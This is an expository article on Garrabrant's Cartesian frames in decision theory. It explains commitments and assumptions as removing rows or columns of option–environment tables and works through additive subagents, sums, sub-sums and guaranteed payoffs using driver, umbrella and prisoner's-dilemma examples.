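# Decomposing an agent into subagents: commitments and assumptions

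## Writing a decision as a table of options, environments and outcomes

In decision theory and related fields, an agent is anything we treat as choosing between options. People, companies and football teams are all agents in this sense. We can often describe one agent as several smaller ones, called its subagents. For example, a person who has promised to be home by seven has fewer options than she had before the promise, and it can help to treat the person before and the person after as two agents and ask how they are related. Similarly, a football team chooses how to play, but each player also chooses something, and the other ten players are part of that player's situation. The main question about subagents is when someone who had only the subagents could rebuild the original agent.

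Answering this question requires a way of describing decisions that works for both the whole agent and its parts. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in 2020 in *Cartesian Frames*, a sequence of online posts. He presents it as a way to add a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, to a bare set of possible worlds. A paper of the same name (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) applied the idea to questions in decision theory and formal epistemology. The basic object in both is a table.

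### Frames and their worlds

A driver has three roads to choose from, under three kinds of weather.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The rows are the driver's options. The columns are the states of the environment, which is everything that affects the outcome and that the driver does not choose. Each cell holds a world, which is one complete possible outcome. Here a single number represents each world and can be read as a score out of ten for the drive.

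A Cartesian frame (or frame) over a set of worlds W consists of a set of options A, a set of environment states E, and a rule that assigns one world in W to each pair of an option and a state. We write a · e for the world that results from option a and state e, so seaside · sun = 7. The definition also allows infinite sets, although we can't then write out the whole table.

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that occur in its cells. For the driver it is {1, 5, 6, 7}. If W contains all the marks from 1 to 10, no combination of road and weather leads to the other six.

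"Complete" means complete at the chosen level of detail. The driver's worlds do not record the weather: the highway leads to world 5 in the rain and to the same world 5 in the sun. In a pair of examples from the slides of a talk that Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gave in the week the sequence began, the worlds do record it. Someone decides whether to take an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. This is the short umbrella table:

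| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| do not carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

If the person can look out of the window before deciding, two further options appear, and the result is the long umbrella table:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| do not carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
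| carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Both tables have the same image, which is all four worlds. The person who can see the weather just has new ways to match those same outcomes to the weather.

Rows and columns play the same part in the definition, so one can turn any frame on its side. The transposed table is the dual of the frame, and in it agent and environment change places. The dual of the short umbrella table is this:

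| | carry | do not carry |
|---|---|---|
| rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain |
| sun | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

The weather now takes the place of the agent, which sounds odd because weather doesn't decide anything. Garrabrant (2020), in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, points out that "possible" may mean different things on the two sides. A possible option is something the agent could do, while a possible environment state may simply reflect what the agent does not know. On that reading, the dual swaps choice and uncertainty. Duality is useful in practice because every theorem about options has a counterpart about environment states, so a result about an agent giving up options (a commitment) comes with a result about an environment losing states (an assumption).

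### When two tables count as the same

Suppose a second driver lives inland and has only the highway and the country road.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The three columns are identical. Since these worlds do not record the weather, it makes no difference to anything in the table, and one column does the work of three:

| | any weather |
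|---|---|
| highway | 5 |
| country road | 6 |

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting every duplicate row and column, in any order, leaves the same table up to the names of the rows and columns. Under this rule, an option is defined entirely by the outcome it leads to in each state, so two options with identical rows are the same option. Anyone who cares about a difference between two options or states that the table treats as identical has to include that difference in the outcomes. For instance, if the inland driver would rather not get wet, the cells could read "5 in rain" and "5 in sun", which would keep the columns distinct.

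The first driver's table has no duplicates. Its columns, from top to bottom, are 1, 5, 6 for rain; 5, 5, 6 for cloud; and 7, 5, 6 for sun. The table is therefore already in its smallest form, and it is not equivalent to the inland driver's.

### Comparing tables that differ

Most pairs of frames are not equivalent, and one still wants to know whether the agent in one of them could stand in for the agent in the other. The tool for this is the morphism. Take a frame C with options A and states E, and a frame D with options B and states F. A morphism from C to D consists of two maps. One map, g, sends each option of C forward to an option of D. The other, h, sends each state of D back to a state of C. Together they have to preserve outcomes: for every option a of C and every state f of D,

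a · h(f) = g(a) · f,

where C's table gives the left side and D's table the right.

For example, let C be the inland driver's small table and D the coastal driver's. The map g sends highway to highway and country road to country road, and h sends rain, cloud and sun all to "any weather". The equation holds in all six cases because the highway gives 5 and the country road gives 6 on both sides. Garrabrant describes a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of C play in D's environment while experiencing it as C's. Here, the inland driver could take over the coastal driver's situation without noticing a change.

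A morphism from C to D also means, roughly, that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, because it can guarantee whatever C's agent can. If some row a of C stays inside a set of worlds S in every state, then so does the row g(a) in D, since each of its cells equals some cell of row a. The long umbrella table is stronger than the short one in this way. The morphism from short to long keeps the weather fixed and sends "carry" and "do not carry" to themselves. No morphism goes back, because the short table has no row that matches "carry only if it rains", with an umbrella in the rain and no umbrella in the sun.

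"Stronger" is only a rough gloss, because there is also a morphism from the coastal driver to the inland one. Let h send "any weather" to cloud, and let g send both seaside and highway to highway, and country road to itself. Under cloud the seaside road gives 5, the same as the highway, so the equation holds again. Each driver is thus at least as strong as the other. The coastal driver has an extra road, while the inland driver has less weather to worry about, like a coastal driver who has been promised cloud. Both can guarantee a 5 or a 6, and the seaside road adds only the chance of a 7 and the risk of a 1. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* has a similar example, from which Garrabrant concludes that his gloss conflates two notions of strength, having more options and facing fewer obstacles.

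In his example, a student can study for a test or ignore it. If she ignores it, she gets a C+ for certain, and if she studies, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and on how demanding her teacher is. Yesterday she could also have copied someone's answers for a sure A+, but she has since ruled that out. There is a morphism from her frame today to yesterday's frame, which had one more row, and another from today's frame to the one she would have if she knew the teacher was demanding, which has one fewer column. There is no morphism in either direction between yesterday's frame and the better-informed one, so the theory doesn't rank either as stronger.

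Morphisms in both directions are therefore not enough for equivalence. The round trip from either side must also replace every row with an exact duplicate. The coastal driver's round trip fails because it turns seaside (1, 5, 7) into highway (5, 5, 5). No other choice of maps would work, because equivalent frames have the same image and these two have the images {1, 5, 6, 7} and {5, 6}. One can settle such questions by inspection for small tables, but Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists between large ones. He conjectures that the problem may be NP-complete, which would make it one of a class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

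### What the modeller has to decide

Writing a decision as a table settles three things that the situation leaves open. One is where the agent stops and the environment begins. The four umbrella worlds fit into the short table, with the person as agent and the weather as environment. They also fit into a table with one row and four columns, where everything that happens, including what happens with the umbrella, belongs to the environment. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, describes this as the point of view of a powerless bystander. The same worlds also fit into a table with four rows and one column, where the person and the weather together form one agent that picks the outcome. Garrabrant uses the word "frame" partly because the line between agent and environment belongs to a way of looking at the world, and several frames over the same worlds can be in use at once.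 Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence in his Alignment Newsletter, gives an example from sport. The agent can be the team, with the pitch and the opponents as its environment, or it can be one player, whose environment then includes the rest of the team.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a later argument from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The paper claims that the boundary of nearly any agent can plausibly be drawn in many places. One example, which goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Another example, from work by Nan Jiang, is a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number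 generator, or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the choice.

Abel and colleagues' "reference frame" includes a boundary, but unlike a Cartesian frame, it also specifies what makes a system the source of its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call their argument purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. It gives good reason to expect that a boundary is something one chooses, but leaves open which choices are better. The three further decisions matter because it is easy to write down a well-formed Cartesian frame for something that isn't an agent. Shah deliberately does this for the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets either melt or don't. Putting something in the rows of the table means deciding to treat it as choosing, and the theory takes that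 decision as given.

The modeller also has to decide how finely to describe the worlds. Suppose someone chooses between fruit and chocolate. Which kind of each is left depends on whether she comes early or late, and she can't control that.

| | early | late |
|---|---|---|
| fruit | apple | pear |
| chocolate | dark | milk |

A coarser description keeps only the distinction between fruit and chocolate. To get it, one applies to every cell a map p from the fine worlds to the coarse ones, so that the new table has p(a · e) wherever the old one had a · e:

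| | early | late |
|---|---|---|
| fruit | fruit | fruit |
| chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |

Now the columns are duplicates and the table shrinks to one column. She fully controls the outcome under the coarse description, but only part of it under the fine one. Her options are the same in both cases, so what an agent controls depends on the terms used to describe the outcomes. Coarsening the description can make inequivalent frames equivalent, but it never makes equivalent frames inequivalent. Two descriptions can differ far more than these do. Garrabrant mentions a model that specifies the universe down to the subatomic level, alongside a set of high-level descriptions of the same universe.

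Each row is an act in the short umbrella table and a policy in the long one, where a policy is a rule for choosing an act based on the weather. In the long table, "carry" is therefore the policy of carrying whatever the weather. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* argues that the table doesn't show which of its four rows are basic. We could treat carrying and not carrying as the basic options and build the other two rows from them, but we could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and define "carry" as the policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it is sunny.

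The number of policies grows quickly. A coastal driver who sees the weather first chooses one of three roads for each of three kinds of weather, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Under cloud the seaside road and the highway both lead to 5, so many of these policies are duplicates, and 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 distinct rows remain. Using policies as rows also lets a table with no notion of time represent a process that takes time. For example, each row can be a complete plan for a game of chess, and each world can be the record of a whole game. Game theorists do this when they turn a game tree, which shows the order of moves (the extensive form), into a table of strategies (the normal form). Garrabrant describes much of his project as an attempt to do the reverse and recover who knew what, and when, from the table alone.

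### Where the theory comes from and what it leaves out

Game theory is one of three "conceptual parents" that Garrabrant names in his slides. Another is Judea Pearl's work on causality, which derives causal diagrams from patterns in a probability distribution, much as Garrabrant hopes to derive time and observation from patterns in a table. The third is the model of an agent that Marcus Hutter uses in his theory of artificial intelligence, in which agent and environment are separate from the start and exchange actions and observations step by step. Garrabrant wanted to keep what is useful in Hutter's model while treating the separation as an approximation. The word "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, because the agent in Hutter's model stands apart from the world as the soul does in Descartes's philosophy. It also refers to the Cartesian product, the set of all pairs of an option and a state.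 Garrabrant published the first of the twelve posts on 22 October 2020 and the last, which is about time, on 11 November. His paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild appeared in September 2021.

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which category theorists had already studied, and the 2021 paper builds its calculus of actions on the mathematics of those spaces. The definition of a morphism, the dual and several ways of combining two tables into one all existed before anyone read the rows as options. Much of the notation comes from linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption and for which Chu spaces provide models. Garrabrant acknowledges this earlier work, but he gives the objects a new name because reading them as agents and environments suggests questions that earlier researchers had no reason to ask, chiefly how to define a subagent.

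A frame contains no probabilities and no preferences. The driver's table does not give the chance of rain, and the theory does not treat a 7 as better than a 5. It uses only whether two cells hold the same world. So the highway stays in the table even though the country road gives a higher mark in all weathers, and the theory gives no reason to take or avoid the seaside road. Choosing a road requires adding both probabilities and preferences. A driver who wants the highest average mark and thinks the three kinds of weather equally likely expects about 4.3 from the seaside road and 6 from the country road, so should prefer the country road. If the same driver rules out cloud, the seaside road is better only when the probability of sun is above five sixths. Garrabrant deliberately left out probabilities and preferences to work out what agents could do before what they will or should do. He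 allowed that utility functions, and facts about what the agent actually does, might be added to the framework later.

Shah describes the formalism as a way of thinking about agency and warns readers not to expect a new result, such as a method for finding agents inside a neural network. He adds that it can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws, because it starts from free choice between options and describes what agency looks like from the inside. He still considers it useful, because people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent without a good formal account of it. Frames make it possible to compare different ways of drawing that line, he writes, and to give "subagent" a precise meaning. He left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive.

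## Committing: removing options and rebuilding the agent from the parts

Suppose the coastal driver promises a friend that she will not take the country road. Her table loses a row and otherwise stays as it was:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A frame C has a row for each option in A and a column for each environment state in E. Keeping only the rows in a subset B of A, with every column and outcome in those rows unchanged, gives the frame of an agent who has committed to choosing from B. The remaining rows, with the same columns, form a second frame. In the example, this second frame has the single row 6, 6, 6 and describes the driver if she had promised to take the country road. Garrabrant calls the two frames brothers in C. In his example, a person has committed to carrying an umbrella, and the brother is the counterfactual version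 of her who committed to leaving it at home.

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* uses the same driver tables. It calls the agent with fewer rows an additive subagent of the agent with more, because adding options is enough to recover the larger agent. In the paper's example, the driver starts with two roads and later discovers the third, but the paper also describes the smaller table as the result of a commitment. Both readings are legitimate because a frame doesn't specify which table came first.

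The exact definition allows for duplicate rows and columns. C is an additive subagent of D if there are a set of options Y, a subset X of Y, a set of states Z, and a rule f giving a world for each option in Y and state in Z, such that

- C is equivalent to the table with rows X, columns Z and outcomes f(x, z), and
- D is equivalent to the table with rows Y, columns Z and outcomes f(y, z).

Because the definition requires only equivalence, an additive subagent's table can have fewer columns than the original. If the coastal driver rules out the seaside road, the remaining table is equivalent to the inland driver's one-column table. The inland driver is therefore an additive subagent of the coastal driver, and the inland driver's brother is the row 1, 5, 7. The short umbrella table consists of two of the long one's four rows, so a person who can't see the weather has the same frame as a person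 who can see it and has committed to ignoring it.

Not every smaller table arises this way. A driver who knows that it will rain has the one-column table 1, 5, 6. She is not an additive subagent of the coastal driver, because outcome 1 occurs only in the seaside row, and any table that keeps that row also keeps outcome 7.

Commitments accumulate, in that an additive subagent of an additive subagent of D is also an additive subagent of D. Making the same commitment twice has the same effect as making it once. Every agent is also an additive subagent of itself, because it can commit to nothing.

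### Putting the parts back together

The sum is a standard way to combine two frames when an agent can choose which of them to act in. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates it with Rebecca, who is sitting at a chessboard and could either make a move or put her plate on the board and have lunch. One frame describes Rebecca as a chess player, another describes her as an eater, and in their sum she has the options of both.

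Her environment is more complicated. It has to supply an outcome for each chess move she might make, and also for each thing she might do about lunch. A state of the combined environment is therefore a pair, with one state from each frame. If the first frame has options A and states E, and the second has options B and states F, then the sum has

- the options in A together with those in B, counted separately even if some coincide,
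- every pair (e, f) with e in E and f in F as a state, and
- the outcome a · e when the agent chooses an option a from the first frame, and b · f when she chooses an option b from the second.

We can try this on the short umbrella table. Committing to carry leaves one row, and committing not to carry leaves the other. Each part has two states, rain and sun, so the sum has four:

| | rain either way | rain if I carry, sun if I do not | sun if I carry, rain if I do not | sun either way |
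|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | umbrella, sun |
| do not carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

No two columns are the same, so this table is not equivalent to the original. It has the correct options, but in the two middle columns the weather depends on whether the person carries an umbrella. Deleting those two columns restores the original table.

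The same repair works for every frame and every commitment. The two parts are the rows in B and the rows outside B, both with states E. Each option of C is in exactly one part, so together their options are exactly A. The states of the sum are all pairs (e, f) with e and f in E. The outcome of option a in state (e, f) is a · e if a is in B, and a · f if it is not.

We now keep only the diagonal of the set of pairs, which consists of the pairs whose two members are equal, such as (rain, rain) and (sun, sun). For a pair (e, e), the outcome is a · e whichever part a belongs to, the same as in C. Each state e of C corresponds to exactly one pair (e, e), so the restricted table is C with its columns renamed.

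Sometimes the full sum is equivalent to the original agent without any repair. If the driver's two parts are {seaside, highway} and {country road}, the sum has nine columns, one for each pair of weathers. But the country road gives 6 whatever the weather, so the second weather in each pair makes no difference, and removing duplicates leaves only the three original columns. In general, the number of distinct columns in the sum is the number in the first part multiplied by the number in the second. Here that is 3 × 1 = 3, while for the umbrella it is 2 × 2 = 4. For finite tables, the sum is equivalent to the original exactly when this product equals the number of distinct columns in the original.

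### What the parts leave open

The diagonal argument relies on knowing which state of one part goes with which state of the other. A person who had been given only the two parts might not know this. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, works out how much freedom remains, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Alice scores 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. The sum of Alice committed to cooperating and Alice committed to defecting is this:

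| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns belong only in a game where Bob can see Alice's move, and in this game he can't. Summing takes only the two tables as input, so it can't distinguish the two games.

A sub-sum is what remains after one deletes some columns of the sum, provided the rows from each original frame still form a table equivalent to that frame. Garrabrant finds that seven of the sixteen ways to choose which of the four columns in Alice's table to keep, counting the choice to keep none, are sub-sums. The test in this case is whether all four scores still occur. For example, keeping only "Bob cooperates" and "Bob copies Alice" fails because the first row then reads 2, 2. An Alice committed to cooperating would be certain of a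 2, whereas in her own table she might get a 0.

The seven successes include the full sum, the four tables with one column missing, and the original game. The seventh keeps only the last two columns:

| | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 1 | 3 |

Here Bob's move always depends on Alice's. But if Alice commits to cooperating, she still gets either 2 or 0, and if she commits to defecting, she still gets either 1 or 3, so the parts are the same as in the ordinary game. So someone who has only the two subagents can recover all of the original agent's options, but may also need to know how the environment's states match up across the parts.

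Sub-sums give a second definition of an additive subagent. C is an additive subagent of D if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some frame C′, which is called a brother of C in D. This definition agrees with the first. The diagonal argument proves one direction by turning any commitment into a sub-sum. For the other direction, a sub-sum is a single table in which the rows of C and C′ share the same columns. Removing the rows of C′ is a commitment in the original sense, and it leaves a table equivalent to C.

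The rows an agent gives up in a commitment can serve as its brother, but other choices can work too. If the coastal driver has given up the seaside road, the leftover row 1, 5, 7 is one brother. The two-row frame {seaside, highway} is another, because combining it with {highway, country road} produces a table with two identical highway rows, one of which can be dropped under equivalence.

### Committing to a kind of outcome

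The commitments so far have specified particular options. People often promise a result instead, such as being on time, without saying how they will achieve it. Given a set of worlds S, the corresponding operation keeps every option a that leads to a world in S in every state e of the environment, meaning that a · e is in S for every e.

Let S = {5, 6, 7} for the coastal driver, so that she promises a drive that scores 5, 6 or 7. The highway and the country road qualify. The seaside road doesn't, since it gives a 1 in the rain. Two other operations sound like the opposite of this commitment, and they give different results:

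| operation | rows it keeps | result for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| commit to S | those that lie wholly in S | highway, country road |
| remove the rows that commit to S | those with at least one outcome outside S | seaside |
| commit to the complement of S | those that lie wholly outside S | none |

The last two operations differ because of the seaside row, which lies partly in S and partly outside it. After the second operation, the driver has no option that guarantees at least a 5, but she may still get a 5 or a 7. The third would require her to guarantee a score outside S, such as a 1, and no road does that. Only the second operation gives a brother of the original commitment, because it keeps exactly the rows that the commitment removed.

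When no row is mixed, the second and third operations agree. In the short umbrella table, let S be the two worlds with an umbrella. One row lies wholly in S and the other wholly outside, so removing the row in S has the same result as committing to go without an umbrella. The long table has two mixed rows, "carry only if it rains" and "carry only if it is sunny". Removing the options that guarantee an umbrella leaves three rows, because the agent can still choose to carry one in some weather, whereas committing to go without leaves only one row.

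Commitments to a set of worlds are less flexible than commitments to a set of options. The driver can commit to the seaside road by naming it, but she can't single it out by committing to a set of worlds S. To keep the seaside road, S must contain worlds 1, 5 and 7, which include every world the highway leads to, so the highway stays as well. The second operation can single out the seaside road, with S = {5, 6}.

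Defining a commitment by a set of worlds has the advantage that the same set applies to any frame over W without further instructions. It also gives equivalent results for equivalent frames. Suppose someone adds a second row, "motorway", with the same outcomes as "highway". Ruling out "highway" by name changes nothing, since the agent can still get the same outcomes by choosing "motorway". A commitment to a set of worlds keeps or removes both rows, because their outcomes are the same.

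### What an agent can ensure

A driver can keep her promise of a score in S only if at least one row lies wholly in S. In his slides for *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant calls this ensuring S. An agent can ensure S if it has an option a such that a · e is in S for every state e. It can prevent S if it has an option whose outcomes all lie outside S, and it controls S if it can do both. Ensuring is closed under supersets, meaning that an agent who can ensure S can also ensure any set that contains S. For example, a driver who can guarantee a 5 can also guarantee "a 5 or a 7".

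The coastal driver can ensure {5} by taking the highway and {6} by taking the country road. She can also ensure {1, 5, 7} by taking the seaside road, but this adds nothing, because the highway already ensures every set that contains 5. Of the sixteen subsets of {1, 5, 6, 7}, she can therefore ensure the twelve that contain 5 or 6. If she rules out the seaside road, she can still ensure all twelve. If she rules out the country road instead, she can ensure only the eight that contain 5.

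The second commitment also removes her control over {5}. Before it, she could ensure {5} by taking the highway and prevent it by taking the country road. Afterwards she can still ensure {5} but can't prevent it, because the seaside road leads to a 5 under cloud. Removing rows never makes a new set ensurable or preventable, since both definitions require a row with a certain property and any row in the smaller table was already in the larger one.

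Game theorists had studied the same relation much earlier. They work with game forms, which specify each player's strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but not the players' preferences. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) considers a committee whose members can coordinate their votes. The effectivity function specifies, for each coalition T and set of outcomes B, whether T can force the outcome to be in B.

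A coalition T can be represented as the agent of a frame whose rows are T's joint strategies and whose columns are the joint strategies of everyone else. The sets that T can force are then the sets that this agent can ensure. With two players, one frame and its dual cover both individuals, but with more players each coalition needs its own frame, and an effectivity function records what each coalition can force.

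If two coalitions have no members in common, and one can force an outcome in X while the other can force an outcome in Y, then together they can force an outcome that lies in both X and Y, by each doing what it would have done alone. This property is called superadditivity, and a single frame doesn't express it because it relates different coalitions. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2010) show that an effectivity function comes from some game form exactly when it is superadditive and closed under supersets. Moulin in 1983 and Peleg in 1998 had already proved this by constructing the game form, but Boros and colleagues point out that the strategy sets in those constructions can be doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function, and they propose another construction. Logicians who reason about coalitions use a closely related theorem, which *Beyond Ability* (2026) credits to Pauly.

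These theorems guarantee that at least one game form fits, but several may fit. For example, the coastal and inland drivers can ensure the same sets of worlds. Recording the full range of each option instead, as {1, 5, 7}, {5} and {6}, would distinguish the two drivers but still omit which weather leads to which score. A frame is more detailed than either list, and rebuilding an agent from its parts requires that extra detail.

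Sometimes neither side of a table can settle a question. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) gives a two-player game form with outcomes X, Y and Z in which the first player can't force the outcome into {X, Y} and the second can't force Z. The short umbrella table has the same feature. Let S contain "umbrella, rain" and "no umbrella, sun", the two worlds where the umbrella matches the weather. The person can't ensure a match, because neither row lies wholly in S, and no weather rules one out, because neither column lies wholly outside S.

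### Why fewer options never raise the guaranteed payoff

If we treat the driver's scores as payoffs, an option's guaranteed payoff is its lowest score. The seaside road guarantees 1, the highway 5 and the country road 6. The driver's best guarantee is the largest of these, 6. It falls to 5 when she rules out the country road, but would have stayed at 6 had she ruled out either other road.

No commitment could have raised it. Write u for the payoff of a world. For any subset B of the options A,

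max over a in B of (min over e of u(a · e)) ≤ max over a in A of (min over e of u(a · e)),

because every option considered on the left is also considered on the right. This is the earlier point about ensuring, put into numbers. Guaranteeing a payoff of at least k means ensuring the set of worlds with payoff k or more, and removing rows can't make a new set ensurable.

The same holds for expected payoffs when the probabilities of the states stay fixed. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the driver's best average payoff is 6 with all three roads and 5 without the country road. Based on the table alone, a driver who follows either rule therefore has no reason to give up a road.

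Both results depend on the table and the probabilities staying the same after the commitment. People do benefit from some commitments, because someone else reacts to them. If the friend would cancel the trip unless the driver promised to avoid the country road, the promise would prevent the cancellation as well as remove a road from the list, and comparing rows within one table would miss that benefit.

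### Common mistakes

Treating the full sum as the original agent is a mistake that is easy to miss, because both have the same guarantees. Each row of the sum contains the same worlds as before, only repeated, so the agent can ensure the same sets and has the same guaranteed payoff. But comparisons between options column by column can change. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives Alice a higher score than cooperating whether Bob cooperates (3 against 2) or defects (1 against 0), which is the standard argument for defecting. This argument fails in the full sum, which has a column for "Bob copies Alice" where she gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Using that column to advise Alice would assume that Bob can see her move, which he can't do in the original game.

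Another mistake is to overlook that a commitment may leave no options. If the driver tries to commit to S = {7}, no row qualifies, because the seaside road gives a 7 only in the sun. The definition still produces a frame, with three columns and no rows. Since there are no options, any statement about all of them is true, including both "all remaining roads guarantee a 7" and "all remaining roads guarantee a 1". Yet the agent of this frame can't ensure anything, even the set of all worlds, since ensuring requires an option. The frame's columns are also all duplicates, so every impossible commitment by the driver leads to an equivalent frame. One should check that at least one row remains before drawing conclusions from what the rows have in common. *Beyond Ability* avoids the problem in its definition of a game form by requiring every player to have at least one action.

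A brother can be an empty frame. If an agent commits to keeping all its options, none are left over, so the brother is empty, and adding it back gives the original agent.

People more often confuse a commitment with a prediction. Suppose a friend is almost certain that the driver will take the highway. The friend has no reason to delete the other two rows, because the rows list what the driver could choose, and she could still choose the seaside or the country road. Deleting them would leave only the row 5, 5, 5, which would wrongly imply that the driver can't prevent a 5. She can prevent it by taking the country road.

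If the friend is deciding when to start cooking, the driver's route is part of the friend's environment, so being certain that the driver will take the highway is an assumption, which removes columns from the friend's own table. The finished table doesn't always show whether an assumption or a commitment produced it. The inland driver's table results if the coastal driver gives up the seaside road, but also if she keeps all three roads and assumes cloud. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* has a smaller example, in which agent and environment reach a special outcome only if both take part, and otherwise get a default. If either side is certain not to take part, only the default remains.

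## Assuming: removing states of the environment

The coastal driver reads a forecast that rules out rain. She still has all three roads, but her table has one column fewer:

| | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|
| seaside | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 |

For a frame C with options A and states E, assuming a subset F of E means keeping only the columns in F and leaving the rows and remaining outcomes unchanged. Here F = {cloud, sun}. Assumptions accumulate as commitments do. If the driver first rules out rain and later rules out sun, she ends up with the same table as if she had assumed cloud in one step.

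An assumption can also be about outcomes. Given a set of worlds S, assuming S keeps only the states e for which a · e is in S for every option a. If S = {5, 6, 7}, this keeps cloud (5, 5, 6) and sun (7, 5, 6), because every world in their columns is in S. It removes rain (1, 5, 6) because 1 is not in S, which gives the table above.

Assuming S requires more of the environment than a correct prediction does. Suppose a friend who knows the driver's habits predicts that she will score at least 5. The friend may be right even if it rains, because she may take the highway. Assuming S still rules out rain, because she could score 1 in the rain. As with roads, a set of worlds can't pick out every kind of weather. Any S that keeps sun contains 5, 6 and 7, so it also keeps cloud.

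Committing to the same S removes the seaside road instead. The only 1 is in the cell where the seaside row meets the rain column, and a commitment deletes that cell's row while an assumption deletes its column. The order of the two operations therefore matters. If the driver commits to S first, she gives up the seaside road. Every column then lies in S, so assuming S deletes nothing, and she is left with two roads and three kinds of weather. If she assumes S first, rain is removed and every road lies in S, so committing to S deletes nothing, and she is left with three roads and two kinds of weather. The order doesn't matter when the rows and columns to delete are specified by name rather than through S.

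### Committing on the transposed table

Assuming is the same operation as committing, carried out on the dual. Write C* for the dual of C, with e ⋆ a = a · e as the outcome in row e and column a. For the driver it looks like this:

| | seaside | highway | country road |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| cloud | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| sun | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Committing to F in C* keeps the rows in F and all the columns. Transposing the result gives a table with options A, states F and outcomes a · e, which is the definition of assuming F in C.

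The argument for a set of worlds is just as short. Committing to S in C* keeps a row e if e ⋆ a is in S for every a. Since e ⋆ a = a · e, these are the states that assuming S keeps in C. In symbols,

Assume_S(C)* = Commit_S(C*) and Commit_S(C)* = Assume_S(C*).

Results about commitments carry over to assumptions without new proofs. Making an assumption twice has the same effect as making it once, and assuming the same set of worlds in two equivalent frames produces two equivalent frames.

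An assumption, like a commitment, can be impossible to satisfy. If the driver assumes S = {7}, no column qualifies, which leaves three rows and no columns. Every road then "guarantees" both a 7 and a 1, because there is no state in which either claim is false. The agent can therefore ensure everything after an impossible assumption, whereas it can ensure nothing after an impossible commitment.

### Which frame is the sub-environment

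The table that results from a commitment is an additive subagent of the original. With an assumption, the original is an additive sub-environment of the resulting table, even though the resulting table has fewer environment states. The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* defines C as a sub-environment of D if D* is a subagent of C*, and as an additive sub-environment if D* is an additive subagent of C*.

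Let D be the table after an assumption in C. By the duality, D* is the table after a commitment in C*, so D* is an additive subagent of C*. C is therefore an additive sub-environment of D, and the paper calls D an additive super-environment of C.

The name is confusing, but the convention makes both relations run from the agent who can guarantee less to the agent who can guarantee more. A driver can never guarantee more by giving up roads, or less by ruling out kinds of weather. Let D be the driver's table after she assumes sun. There is a morphism from C to D that keeps every road the same and sends D's only state, sun, to sun in C. There is no morphism from D to C, because the seaside road always gives a 7 in D, so a morphism would need a row of C that reads 7, 7, 7, and C has no such row.

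*Cartesian Frames* proves that a frame's multiplicative subagents, which correspond to members of a team, are exactly its multiplicative sub-environments. When a player moves from the agent to the environment, the agent shrinks and the environment grows at the same time.

### What a false assumption costs

The driver's guarantees under several assumptions are these:

| assumption | seaside | highway | country road | best guarantee |
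|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| no rain | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| sun | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

No guarantee falls when the driver makes an assumption, because the worst case over fewer states can't be worse. With u for the payoff of a world and F for the states she keeps,

max over a in A of (min over e in F of u(a · e)) ≥ max over a in A of (min over e in E of u(a · e)).

This inequality is the reverse of the one for commitments. Ruling out rain raises the seaside road's guarantee from 1 to 5, but the country road is still best. Assuming sun raises the best guarantee from 6 to 7 and makes the seaside road the recommended one.

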